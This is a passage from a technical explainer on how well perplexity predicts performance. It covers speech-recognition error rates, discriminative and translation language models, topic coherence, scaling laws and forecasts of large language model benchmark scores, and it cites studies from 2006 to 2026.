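Ciprian Chelba addressed this problem in *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006). His argument was that a language model fitted to correct sentences learns little about telling them apart from the wrong sentences that an acoustic model proposes. He therefore wanted to measure the uncertainty about the words W that remains once the recogniser has heard the recording A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the correct words given the recording is

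P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / Σ P(A | W′) × P(W′)

where the sum runs over all candidate transcripts W′. The average negative logarithm of this probability takes the place of the ordinary loss. A candidate that doesn't fit the sound adds almost nothing to the sum, so its probability under the language model hardly matters.

If "hour" and "our" are the only candidates that fit the recording, Model A gives the right word a probability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20), or one third. Model B gives it 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or five sixths. The corresponding perplexities are 3 and 1.2, so this measure ranks the two models correctly.

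The drawback is that the result is now specific to one acoustic model and one set of recordings. As a compromise, Nanavati and Rajput (2006) modified perplexity with a measure of how alike words sound, calculated from the acoustic model's parameters without running any recognition experiments. For a set of grammars, they found that the modified perplexity matched recognition results much better than ordinary perplexity did. An IBM patent, *Determining and using acoustic confusability*, likewise defines an "acoustic perplexity" and a synthetic word error rate. Both approaches still require an acoustic model.

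### Training on the recogniser's own mistakes

If the aim is fewer errors, developers can also train the language model on errors in the first place. A discriminative language model, as this type is known, learns to prefer good transcripts to the bad ones that a recogniser actually produces. In its simplest form it has one adjustable number θ for each n-gram and adds these numbers to the recogniser's score:

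new score(W) = recogniser's score(W) + Σ θₖ × (number of times n-gram k occurs in W)

The perceptron, an old and simple learning method, can set these numbers. For each recording with a known transcript, the program finds the candidate with the highest current score and the candidate with the fewest errors. If they differ, it raises θ for the n-grams in the more accurate candidate and lowers it for those in the other. If the recogniser wrote "half an our" for "half an hour", the value for "an hour" goes up by one and the value for "an our" goes down by one. The value for "half an" stays the same because both candidates contain it.

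This addresses all the problems above. The program changes nothing for words that the recogniser already gets right, it learns from the wrong words that the recogniser actually chose, and it only has to rank the candidates correctly. The resulting scores are not probabilities, so the trained model has no perplexity.

But training of this kind needs candidate transcripts from a recogniser, which are much harder to obtain than plain text. In *Distributed Discriminative Language Models for Google Voice-Search*, Jyothi, Johnson and colleagues avoided human transcription by using logged voice searches with the recogniser's own transcripts, keeping only those with high confidence. The recogniser would have made no errors when judged against its own transcripts, so they processed the recordings again with a weaker acoustic model, which produced errors to learn from. The improvement was statistically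 significant but small.

A discriminative model also depends on the recogniser whose errors it was trained on. A better acoustic model makes different mistakes, so some of the corrections become useless and others may do harm. The values learned from "half an our" would not help a translation program, which never has to choose between words by their sound.

### Good translations from scores that are not probabilities

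Machine translation gives a clearer example of a language model that was useful but had no valid perplexity. In the 2000s, translation programs combined a language model with a translation model, just as speech recognisers combined one with an acoustic model. Brants, Popat and colleagues wanted to use n-gram models built from enormous amounts of text (*Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, 2007).

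The usual methods take some probability away from word sequences that occur in the training text and give it to sequences that do not, while keeping the total at one. The calculations that keep the total at one are laborious when the counts are spread over many computers. Brants and colleagues left them out. If a sequence occurs in the text, its score is its relative frequency. If not, the program drops the earliest word of the context, looks up the shorter sequence, and multiplies its score by a penalty. In a patent application with the same title, Brants and colleagues (2008) list never having to calculate normalised probabilities as an advantage.

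Suppose a bigram model has a penalty of 0.4, and only "wine" and "car" ever follow "red" in the training text. Their relative frequencies after "red" already add up to one. Every other word scores 0.4 times its frequency in the whole text. If "wine" and "car" make up 1% of the text, the other words add 0.4 × 0.99, bringing the total to about 1.4. Perplexity is a fair comparison only because every model's probabilities must add up to one. Otherwise, a developer could double every score and halve the "perplexity" without improving any prediction.

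A translation program can use scores that are not proper probabilities because it only compares candidates. As the training text grew, translations made with these scores came close in quality to those made with a standard method that keeps proper probabilities. Someone who accepted only models with a valid perplexity would have rejected the model behind these scores without testing it.

### Topics that predict well and make less sense

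A topic model is a statistical model that sorts documents by theme. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. A topic in which "film", "theater" and "director" have high probabilities is easy to understand, and people use such topics to browse and summarise large collections. Researchers often evaluated these models by the probability they gave to new documents (held-out likelihood), which is equivalent to perplexity.

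Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether a better likelihood meant clearer topics. They trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. In one test, people saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with a sixth word from elsewhere and had to find the intruder. The intruder is easy to find in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". But for a real topic containing "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven out of eight people picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words. In a second test, people saw a document's title and opening with four topics and had to pick the topic that did not belong. Eight paid online workers did each task.

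The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that often occur together, usually had the best held-out likelihood. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its log likelihood per word corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,615, compared with 1,680 for latent Dirichlet allocation, the most common kind of topic model. But people generally did worse at finding intruders in the correlated model's topics. In the first test, models with better likelihood tended to have less coherent topics on both collections. In the second test, agreement with people fell as likelihood rose for the correlated model, and hardly changed with the number of topics for two of the models.

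The test itself may explain part of this result. Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder in the correlated model may come from a related topic, which makes it harder to find. There were also only nine trained models for each collection. But the result makes sense even without these problems, because likelihood depends on the final word probabilities, and many different sets of topics can produce nearly the same ones. A person browsing documents, unlike a speech recogniser, never uses those probabilities.

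### The case for keeping perplexity

Perplexity was still quick to compute, reproducible and independent of the recogniser, and no proposed replacement had all three advantages while predicting errors much better. Chelba's measure depends on the recogniser, and so in practice does that of Ito and colleagues, because its thresholds do. Clarkson and Robinson's measure requires only text and a language model, but it gave the smallest improvement over perplexity in predicting errors.

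Perplexity is also more sensitive than the word error rate. It changes whenever the probability of a spoken word changes, so it can reveal a slight improvement in prediction that would be lost in the noise of a recognition test. A model trained for general prediction can also be used in a recogniser, a translation program or a file compressor, unlike one trained on a recogniser's errors.

In theory, if a recogniser knew the true probabilities of both the words and the sounds, choosing the most probable transcript would give it the highest possible chance of getting the whole sentence right. Perplexity is lowest when the language model has the true probabilities, so minimising it is the right final goal. But each reduction in perplexity along the way doesn't guarantee fewer errors, and n-gram models were a long way from the true probabilities.

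In 1998, the broadcast news transcription systems from the French laboratory LIMSI and Cambridge's HTK group still used weights that minimised perplexity to combine language models from several sources. Clarkson and Robinson expected their own weights to reduce errors in such systems, though the gain in their experiments had never exceeded 0.4 percentage points.

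## Does the link hold in today's speech recognisers?

Lower perplexity still goes with fewer errors in today's recognisers, but the same improvement usually removes a much smaller share of them than it did in older systems. Zeineldeen and colleagues tested this in 2026 on single neural networks trained to turn recordings directly into text. Older systems got all their information about likely word sequences from a separate language model, whereas a neural recogniser also learns some from its transcribed training speech. Many researchers now publish results without an external language model, because adding one can bring little gain and makes recognition slower and more complex.

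### Two recognisers and two tasks

One kind of recogniser in the experiments uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Its network, the encoder, converts the recording into a series of short frames. For each frame, it gives a probability to every token and to a blank, regardless of what it chose for the other frames. A program then merges adjacent repeated tokens and then removes the blanks. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, illustrate this with the word "see", whose frames might read s, blank, e, e, blank, e. The second blank stops the word's two e's from being merged.

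The other kind, an attention-based encoder-decoder, adds a second network that writes the transcript one token at a time. This decoder uses both the recording and the tokens it has already written, so it works much like a language model that also takes audio as input.

Zeineldeen and colleagues used two collections of speech. LibriSpeech has 960 hours of people reading English audiobooks, with separate test sets for easier and harder recordings; the results below are for the harder set. AppTek Spanish, a company's own collection, has about 12,000 hours of spontaneous speech, including call-centre conversations. For LibriSpeech they trained external language models with 2 to 96 layers, using the transformer design of today's large language models. For Spanish they also trained n-gram models and LSTMs, an older type of neural network. They retuned the weight of the external model's scores for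 each task.

### A smaller slope

With the CTC recognisers, the points did not follow one power law over the whole range. The curve was steeper at low perplexities, so Zeineldeen and colleagues fitted one slope on each side of a split:

| Task | Perplexity | Slope | Errors removed by halving perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
| LibriSpeech | above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
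| Spanish | below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
| Spanish | above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the power law. With the slope of 0.58 from the old *Wall Street Journal* results, halving perplexity would have removed about a third of the errors. On the Spanish task, the fitted error rate is 9.4% at a perplexity of 400 and 9.1% at 200.

The LibriSpeech slopes were similar on a second test set (0.246 and 0.103). But Zeineldeen and colleagues added a split only where the plot showed a clear bend, so the exact split points are not very reliable, and a smooth curve might fit just as well.

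Perplexity still ranked the types of model correctly. On the Spanish task, the transformers led to the fewest errors, followed by the LSTMs and then the n-gram models. A developer could still use perplexity to choose among them, but it would be a poor guide to how much the choice affected the number of errors.

### Changing perplexity without changing the transcript

Zeineldeen and colleagues also changed the perplexity of a single language model without retraining it. They used a setting called temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

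P_T(w | history) = P(w | history)^(1/T) / Σ P(v | history)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. At T = 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, as in the earlier three-word example.

On LibriSpeech, the unchanged model had a perplexity of 34.1 and an error rate of 3.75%. At T = 0.5, its perplexity was about four times as high, at 135.1, but its error rate was only 3.81%. The line fitted to separately trained models would predict about 4.8% at that perplexity. Over all seven temperatures, the error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. It was lowest at T = 1.2, where perplexity was slightly higher than the unchanged model's.

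The logarithm of the formula shows why so little changed:

log P_T(w | history) = (1/T) × log P(w | history) − log Σ P(v | history)^(1/T)

The first term multiplies every log probability by the same number. Retuning the language model's weight cancels this, so at T = 2, doubling the weight restores the original scores. The second term is the same for every token that could follow a given history, so it can't change their order. But it differs between histories, which can slightly change the ranking of whole sentences. Perplexity has no adjustable weight, so it reflects the full effect of the distortion.

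A similar problem came up with Qwen2, a family of large language models from Alibaba. Perplexity on a set of sentences includes the probability that the model gives to the end of each one. Using a line break as the end marker, instead of the model's own, lowered the per-word perplexity of the 0.5-billion-parameter version from 355.5 to 167.4 but left the error rate at 4.42%. For a 15-word sentence, this difference in perplexity amounts to about 17 bits on a single marker. Every candidate transcript of a recording has to end, so a penalty that is much the same for all of them hardly affects which one the recogniser chooses.

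Even without the line break, Qwen2 was more useful than one would expect from its perplexity. Zeineldeen and colleagues' best-known comparison model, a transformer trained on the LibriSpeech text, had a perplexity of 54.5 per word and an error rate of 3.75%. The two Qwen2 models had perplexities of about 250 and 356 but still lowered the error rate from 5.02% without a language model to 4.29% and 4.42%.

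Further training on LibriSpeech text brought Qwen2's perplexity close to the transformer's, but its error rate remained higher while it used its own tokens. When Zeineldeen and colleagues switched it to the recogniser's tokens, the smaller Qwen2 model had an error rate of 3.76% and the larger one 3.65%, the lowest of all.

Timing may explain part of this. A recogniser can add the language model's score at every token only if both split text in the same way. With Qwen2's own tokens, the scores were added every ten frames, and the search could discard the right candidate before then. Working with a different collection of speech, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (*LLMs and Speech*, 2026) added the scores as soon as each word was complete. With the smaller Qwen2 model, they got nearly the same error rate using its own tokens (5.29%) as using the recogniser's (5.30%).

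### What the recogniser has already learned

The slope was much smaller for Spanish. Zeineldeen and colleagues suggest that this is because the external language model could add less to what the recogniser had already learned from its transcripts. The LibriSpeech language models were trained on about 800 million words, 80 times the 10 million in the transcribed speech. For Spanish, the external text had 700 million words, only about 6 times the 120 million in the transcripts.

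An earlier comparison had a similar result. Zeyer, Irie and colleagues (2018), in *Improved training of end-to-end attention models for speech recognition*, found that an external language model removed 17% to 27% of the errors on LibriSpeech, but 10% or less on the telephone conversations of Switchboard, where the external text was only about nine times the size of the transcripts. In both comparisons, however, the tasks also differ in speaking style and recording quality. Klakow and Peters had already seen smaller slopes under harder acoustic conditions, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference.

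A recogniser's internal language model is what it has learned about word sequences from its transcripts. This can cause trouble when developers add an external language model, because the system then counts some of the same evidence twice. Suppose "hour" and "our" sound identical, and "our" was three times as common in similar places in the transcripts. The recogniser might then give "our" a probability of 0.75 and "hour" 0.25. If the external model gives them 0.02 and 0.05, the products are 0.0150 and 0.0125, so the system picks "our", even though the sound favoured neither word and the stronger external model gave "hour" the higher probability.

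The remedy comes from Bayes' rule. For a given recording A, P(A | W) is proportional to P(W | A) / P(W), so dividing by the recogniser's own expectation of the words leaves an estimate of the acoustic evidence alone. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

score(W) = log P(W | A) + λ × log P_external(W) − γ × log P_internal(W)

Here λ and γ are adjustable weights. In the example, if the internal model gives "our" a probability of 0.09 and "hour" 0.03, dividing by these gives the two words equal scores. The recogniser then chooses "hour" because the external model gives it a higher probability.

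Nobody can read the internal model directly. In principle, one could estimate it by averaging the recogniser's predictions over all possible recordings, but this is impractical. In *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*, Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021) instead froze the recogniser, cut its decoder off from the recording, and trained a very small network to supply a substitute input that made the decoder's perplexity as low as possible. On harder LibriSpeech recordings, the error rate was 7.59% when they simply added an external model, and 6.53% when they also subtracted the resulting estimate of the internal model.

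In the 2026 experiments, Zeineldeen and colleagues used this method with an encoder-decoder. Without subtraction, the slope was 0.19 below a perplexity of about 100 and almost zero above it. The internal language model had a perplexity of 110, and they suggest that an external model helps little if it predicts text less well than the internal one. With subtraction, the slope below 100 rose to 0.29, so halving perplexity would remove 18% of the errors instead of 12%. On the fitted lines, an external model with a perplexity of 40 gives an error rate of 4.3% without subtraction and 3.9% with it.

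The 2018 results of Zeyer and colleagues are consistent with such a threshold. Their 4-gram model had a perplexity of 88 and barely changed the error rate on one set of LibriSpeech recordings, from 14.37% to 14.31%. Their LSTM had a perplexity of 66 and lowered it to 11.52%.

However, the curve in the 2026 experiment stayed flat above 100 even after subtraction, when the internal model should have mattered less. The tuning may be responsible. If an external model is too weak to help, the best weight for it is close to zero, so the recogniser works almost alone and the curve would be flat with or without subtraction.

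CTC recognisers have internal language models too, although they choose each frame's token separately. The encoder takes in the whole recording, so what it computes for one frame can reflect the words around it. *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC* (Yang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested a recogniser trained on audiobooks on TED talks. Subtracting an estimate of its internal language model worked better when the estimate took earlier tokens into account than when it was based only on how common each token was.

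They also found that perplexity did not predict which estimate was best to subtract. One with a perplexity of 255 on the talks gave an error rate of 14.4%, while another with a perplexity of 297 gave 13.8%. This makes sense because the estimate is supposed to match what the recogniser has learned, including its mistakes, so an estimate that predicts the text better than the recogniser's internal model does is a worse match.

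### Less sound, more help from text

If an external model helps by filling gaps in the recogniser's knowledge, it should help more when the gaps are larger. Zeineldeen and colleagues tested this by dividing LibriSpeech recordings into windows and preventing a CTC recogniser's encoder from using any sound outside the current window.

With the full recording, the best external model lowered the average error rate from 5.00% to 3.88%, removing 22% of the errors. With windows of 0.3 seconds, it lowered the rate from 40.83% to 18.05%, removing 56%. It removed 32% of the errors with windows of 4.8 seconds and about 24% with windows of 9.6 seconds or more.

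A short window removes acoustic evidence and also makes it harder for the encoder to learn which words go together. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The external model made up for only part of the loss. With 0.3-second windows, the error rate remained more than four times as high as with the full recording.

### Stronger recognisers gain less

An external language model helps less when the recogniser has itself learned more about language. In *Deep Speech 2* (2015), adding one removed 48% of a five-layer network's errors in English but 36% of a nine-layer network's. The paper attributes the difference to the larger network's stronger internal language model.

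More transcribed speech also seems to reduce the benefit of an external language model. In *An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model* (2017), Kannan, Wu and colleagues at Google found that an external model lowered the error rate from 10.3% to 6.9% on the small *Wall Street Journal* collection, but only from 7.7% to 7.0% on voice search, where the recogniser had 12,500 hours of training speech. They also tried two n-gram models on voice search. The larger took up 40 times as much memory but lowered the error rate only from 7.4% to 7.2%. For languages with little transcribed speech, *Whisper-LM* (2025) reports that external models removed up to 51% of the errors.

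In Schmitt and colleagues' experiments with 25,000 hours of speech, replacing a Qwen2 model with a perplexity of 59 with a larger one with a perplexity of 45 lowered the error rate only from 5.29% to 5.18%, a slope of about 0.08. Qwen2 was trained on far more text than the transcripts contained, so the ratio of external text to transcripts can't by itself explain small slopes.

Developers are also building more knowledge of language into the recogniser itself. On the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of recognisers, the systems with the lowest average error rates used a transformer or a large language model as their decoder. CTC systems were faster but less accurate. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes a CTC recogniser that IBM trained partly on what a large language model had learned. Such systems may have no external language model whose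 perplexity could be measured.

The clearest comparison comes from *Delayed Fusion* (Hori, Kocour and colleagues, 2025), which added the same small language model to two versions of a recogniser. The model was trained only on the transcripts of the recogniser's own training speech. It lowered the error rate from 6.41% to 5.95% when the recogniser used CTC alone, but only from 5.64% to 5.61% when the recogniser also used an attention decoder, which had learned from the same transcripts. Mistral 7B, a large language model trained on far more text, still lowered the 5.64% rate to 5.22%. The small model's perplexity was the same in both cases, but this mattered much less when the rest of the system already supplied the same knowledge.

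## When does lower perplexity predict what a large language model can do?

Perplexity tracks a large language model's ability much more closely than a speech recogniser's, because the language model answers a question from its own predictions alone. A speech recogniser also uses the recording, so better prediction of the text may add little. Models trained on the same text usually do about equally well on a task when their losses are equal, whatever their size. It is harder to forecast how far a score will rise as the loss falls, and comparing models by loss can mislead when they were trained on different text.

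### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the pretraining loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude as developers add parameters, training text and compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). Such regularities are known as scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues made popular in 2022. For a model with p parameters trained on d tokens,

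loss = E + A / p^α + B / d^β

Researchers fit the constants A, B, E, α and β to a set of trained models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so it is an estimate of the text's entropy. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little text.

Compute is roughly 6 × p × d, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice at every budget C, the avoidable loss also follows a power law:

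loss − E ∝ C^(−αβ / (α + β))

If α and β were both 0.3, for example, the exponent would be −0.15. Ten times the compute would then remove 29% of the avoidable loss, and a hundred times would remove half.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers who followed this advice trained their models on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details that have the largest effect in small models, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that tuning matters most. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. When they tried 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters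 accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million.

### Why prediction can require reasoning

A scaling law forecasts only the loss. One reason to treat loss as a sign of ability is that many kinds of knowledge and skill help to predict text. Grammar makes "are" more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and knowing geography helps predict the word after "The capital of Australia is". Other words depend on an inference, as in "Ben is taller than Carla, and Anna is taller than Ben. The shortest of the three is". Grammar and context narrow the next word down to three names. A model that can't work out the answer can do no better than give each name a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.6 bits, while a model that can may give "Carla" a probability close to 1, for a loss near zero.

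In a text of 1,000 tokens, making this inference would lower the average loss by only 0.0016 bits per token and perplexity by 0.1%. A small drop in perplexity can therefore reflect a substantial new ability. Common phrases and simple grammar are easier to learn than inferences like this one, so later reductions in loss should depend more on knowledge and reasoning than early ones.

People had made this argument long before large language models. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a proposal to replace the Turing test with a test of text compression. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed only about 1 bit because they also used their knowledge of the world and the logic of the text. One objection was that a powerful compressor might not easily turn into a general artificial intelligence.

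Average loss also doesn't directly measure performance on any particular task. To answer a question, a model has to give the right answer a high probability after that question. Pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in all the documents, few of which may resemble the question. Researchers therefore have to test whether the loss on the right answer falls as the average loss does.

### One curve for models of every size

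In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens for each. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 12 tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

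On each task, the results for all three sizes fell on a single curve, so a small model trained on more text scored about the same as a large model trained on less when their losses were equal. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994. Du and colleagues then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Unlike the checkpoints, these models had finished their training, but they followed the same pattern.

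Scores on eight tasks improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9, and then began to rise. One of the four was MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, where accuracy stayed around 25% until that point. The others were a Chinese exam collection and the word problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. None of the 28 smaller models did much better than chance on these four tasks. Nobody could have predicted the later improvement on MMLU from these models' scores, even though their loss was falling smoothly.

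Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Du and colleagues replaced size with loss. In their definition, an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. The scaling law connects the two definitions. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with p parameters is

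L(p) = L∞ + (p₀ / p)^α

where L∞ is the loss of an unlimitedly large model trained on that text, and p₀ and α are fitted constants. If the ability appears at a loss of η, setting L(p) equal to η gives the size at which it appears:

p = p₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training text lowers L∞, which reduces the model size needed. This helps explain how a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters could beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on MMLU. The LLaMA model was trained on more text, which its developers had also filtered better.

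### How the choice of metric can create a jump

A sudden rise in a score doesn't always mean a sudden change in the model. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities appear because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer has ten tokens, that a model gives each of them the same probability, and that the answer counts only if all ten are right:

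| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 bits | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 59.9% |

The loss halves between the first two rows, but the score hardly changes. Most of the improvement in score comes later, from much smaller reductions in loss. Multiple-choice accuracy has a similar problem, because raising the right option's probability doesn't change the accuracy until that option becomes the most probable.

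Du and colleagues tested this explanation on the two exam collections with two measures that change gradually. The first, the probability the model gave to the right option, stayed flat and then began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but to no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options a probability of 0.25. A model can improve that much just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers.

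So the choice of metric can't explain every threshold. But Du and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the math word problems, where a model must write out its reasoning and get the answer exactly right. Schaeffer's explanation is most plausible for tasks like these.

### Models from different developers

Du and colleagues' own models all had the same training text, tokens and design. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models that differed in all three. They collected about 100 million characters each of recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, hoping the models had not yet trained on them. They measured each model's loss on this text in bits per character and compared it with the model's scores on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

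Averaged over all the texts and benchmarks, the correlation between loss and score was −0.93. Only 19 of the 31 models were general-purpose and were tested on every benchmark; the others specialised in code or mathematics. Scores typically differed from a straight-line fit by 3.1 percentage points. Loss can therefore be used to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it could easily put two models in the wrong order if their scores differ by only a point or two.

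Loss predicted benchmark scores better when it was measured on text that resembled the task. Scores on mathematics benchmarks correlated much more weakly with loss on web pages than with loss on mathematics papers. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks, which are closer to exam questions. When models solved word problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

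Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison, which made the correlation stronger. These models gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in the benchmark questions, which suggests that the questions had been in their training data. All three also generally scored higher than their loss on new papers would predict. When a model's benchmark score is far above what its loss on new text would suggest, that is a reason to check whether the model has seen the questions.

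### The training text sets the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for what determines the relation between loss on general text and loss on tasks. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed the training text, the tokens, the model's design, its size, the length of its context and the training settings. As their measure of ability they took the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question. In most cases the two losses followed a power law:

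task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given text could reach on the general text and on the task, respectively. K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training text moved the whole curve. The other changes had little or no effect, even when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. They also compared models of about 420 million parameters after some 8 billion tokens of training. In the table, text loss is the average over five collections of general text, and task loss is the average over five tasks:

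| Model | Training text | Text loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and the other on C4 (general web pages), had the same text loss, but the C4 model gave the tokens of correct answers less than half as much probability on average. The models trained on The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, had the lowest text loss but did worse on the tasks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Among models trained on the same text, the differences in task loss were much smaller.

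These results are about task loss, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the Mamba models never beat chance, but their loss on the correct answers fell along the predicted curve. A model may be learning what answers to science questions look like, which makes the wrong options more probable too. The same problem arose with "hour" and "our" in speech recognition, where the choice also depended on the probability of the competing word.

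Lourie, Cho and colleagues use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" to mean that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they have the same loss. Lower loss doesn't always bring a higher score, because the curve relating the two can be flat or even turn downwards on a given task. They largely take the correspondence as given, but they also checked it on models with 4 to 268 million parameters, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. On each of several multiple-choice tasks, models of different sizes and randomly chosen designs lay along one curve, though it was sometimes noisy.

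They then used it to decide whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, should come before or after its main calculations. Both versions had similar accuracy at equal loss, so they only needed to compare how much compute each took to reach a given loss. The version that normalises first took less at the sizes they tested. The models were too small to do much on harder benchmarks, so these checks provide little evidence about the abilities of today's largest models.

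Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found a similar pattern in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained repeatedly on the same text. Validation loss, the loss on held-out text, was lowest when each update used about 64 sequences. Results on eight tasks were mostly best at a similar number, but they were noisier, especially when Min measured accuracy instead of bits per byte.

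### Why forecasts of scores often fail

Developers would like to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. A common method has two steps. A scaling law fitted to smaller models first predicts the large model's loss from its compute. A second curve, also fitted to smaller models, then turns this loss into a score. It is often S-shaped:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the predicted loss, b is the score for guessing, and a + b is the highest possible score. The constant k determines how steeply the score rises, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and a + b. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models, but with the loss on correct answers instead of general text.

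The second step works only if the curve seen in small models continues for larger ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked for such curves in the results of an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped late, varied too much, or showed no trend.

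The choice of validation text could also reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, using CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models when the two had equal loss on C4 text, but lower when they had equal loss on program code. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4, so training on it lowers the loss on code without helping as much with conversation.

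Even the same task can give different results in different studies. Gadre's study and a later one had ten tasks in common, and the trends looked clearly different on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other. The two studies used different numbers of answer options.

The 39% figure is consistent with the correspondence at fixed data. Lourie, Hu and Cho would count a task as a failure if scores stayed at chance and then jumped, because nobody could have extrapolated the jump from weaker models. The task would still fit the correspondence if scores jumped at the same loss for every model, as in Du and colleagues' experiments. A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two designs without being able to predict how either will perform at a much larger scale.

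### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that forecasts can work better without the loss in the middle. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With 20 training tokens per parameter, scores followed a simple law:

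−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, and C is compute. A and α differ between benchmarks. If ten times the compute halves −log Q, then each tenfold increase replaces the score with its square root. A score of 0.4% would rise to 6%, then 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. The curve looks flat, then steep, then flat again, but one formula describes all of it.

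Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On average, the predictions were off by 2.0% of the actual score, compared with 6.4% to 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors that build up across the two steps. For example, if accuracy changes by 40 points for each unit of loss, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the forecast by 2 points, before counting any error in the second curve.

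The size of the advantage is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports an average error of 4.7% for the direct law, with errors ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a programming benchmark. In the same experiments, an S-shaped curve relating accuracy to loss explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy, so the result isn't evidence that loss and ability are unrelated.

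### Conditions for the link

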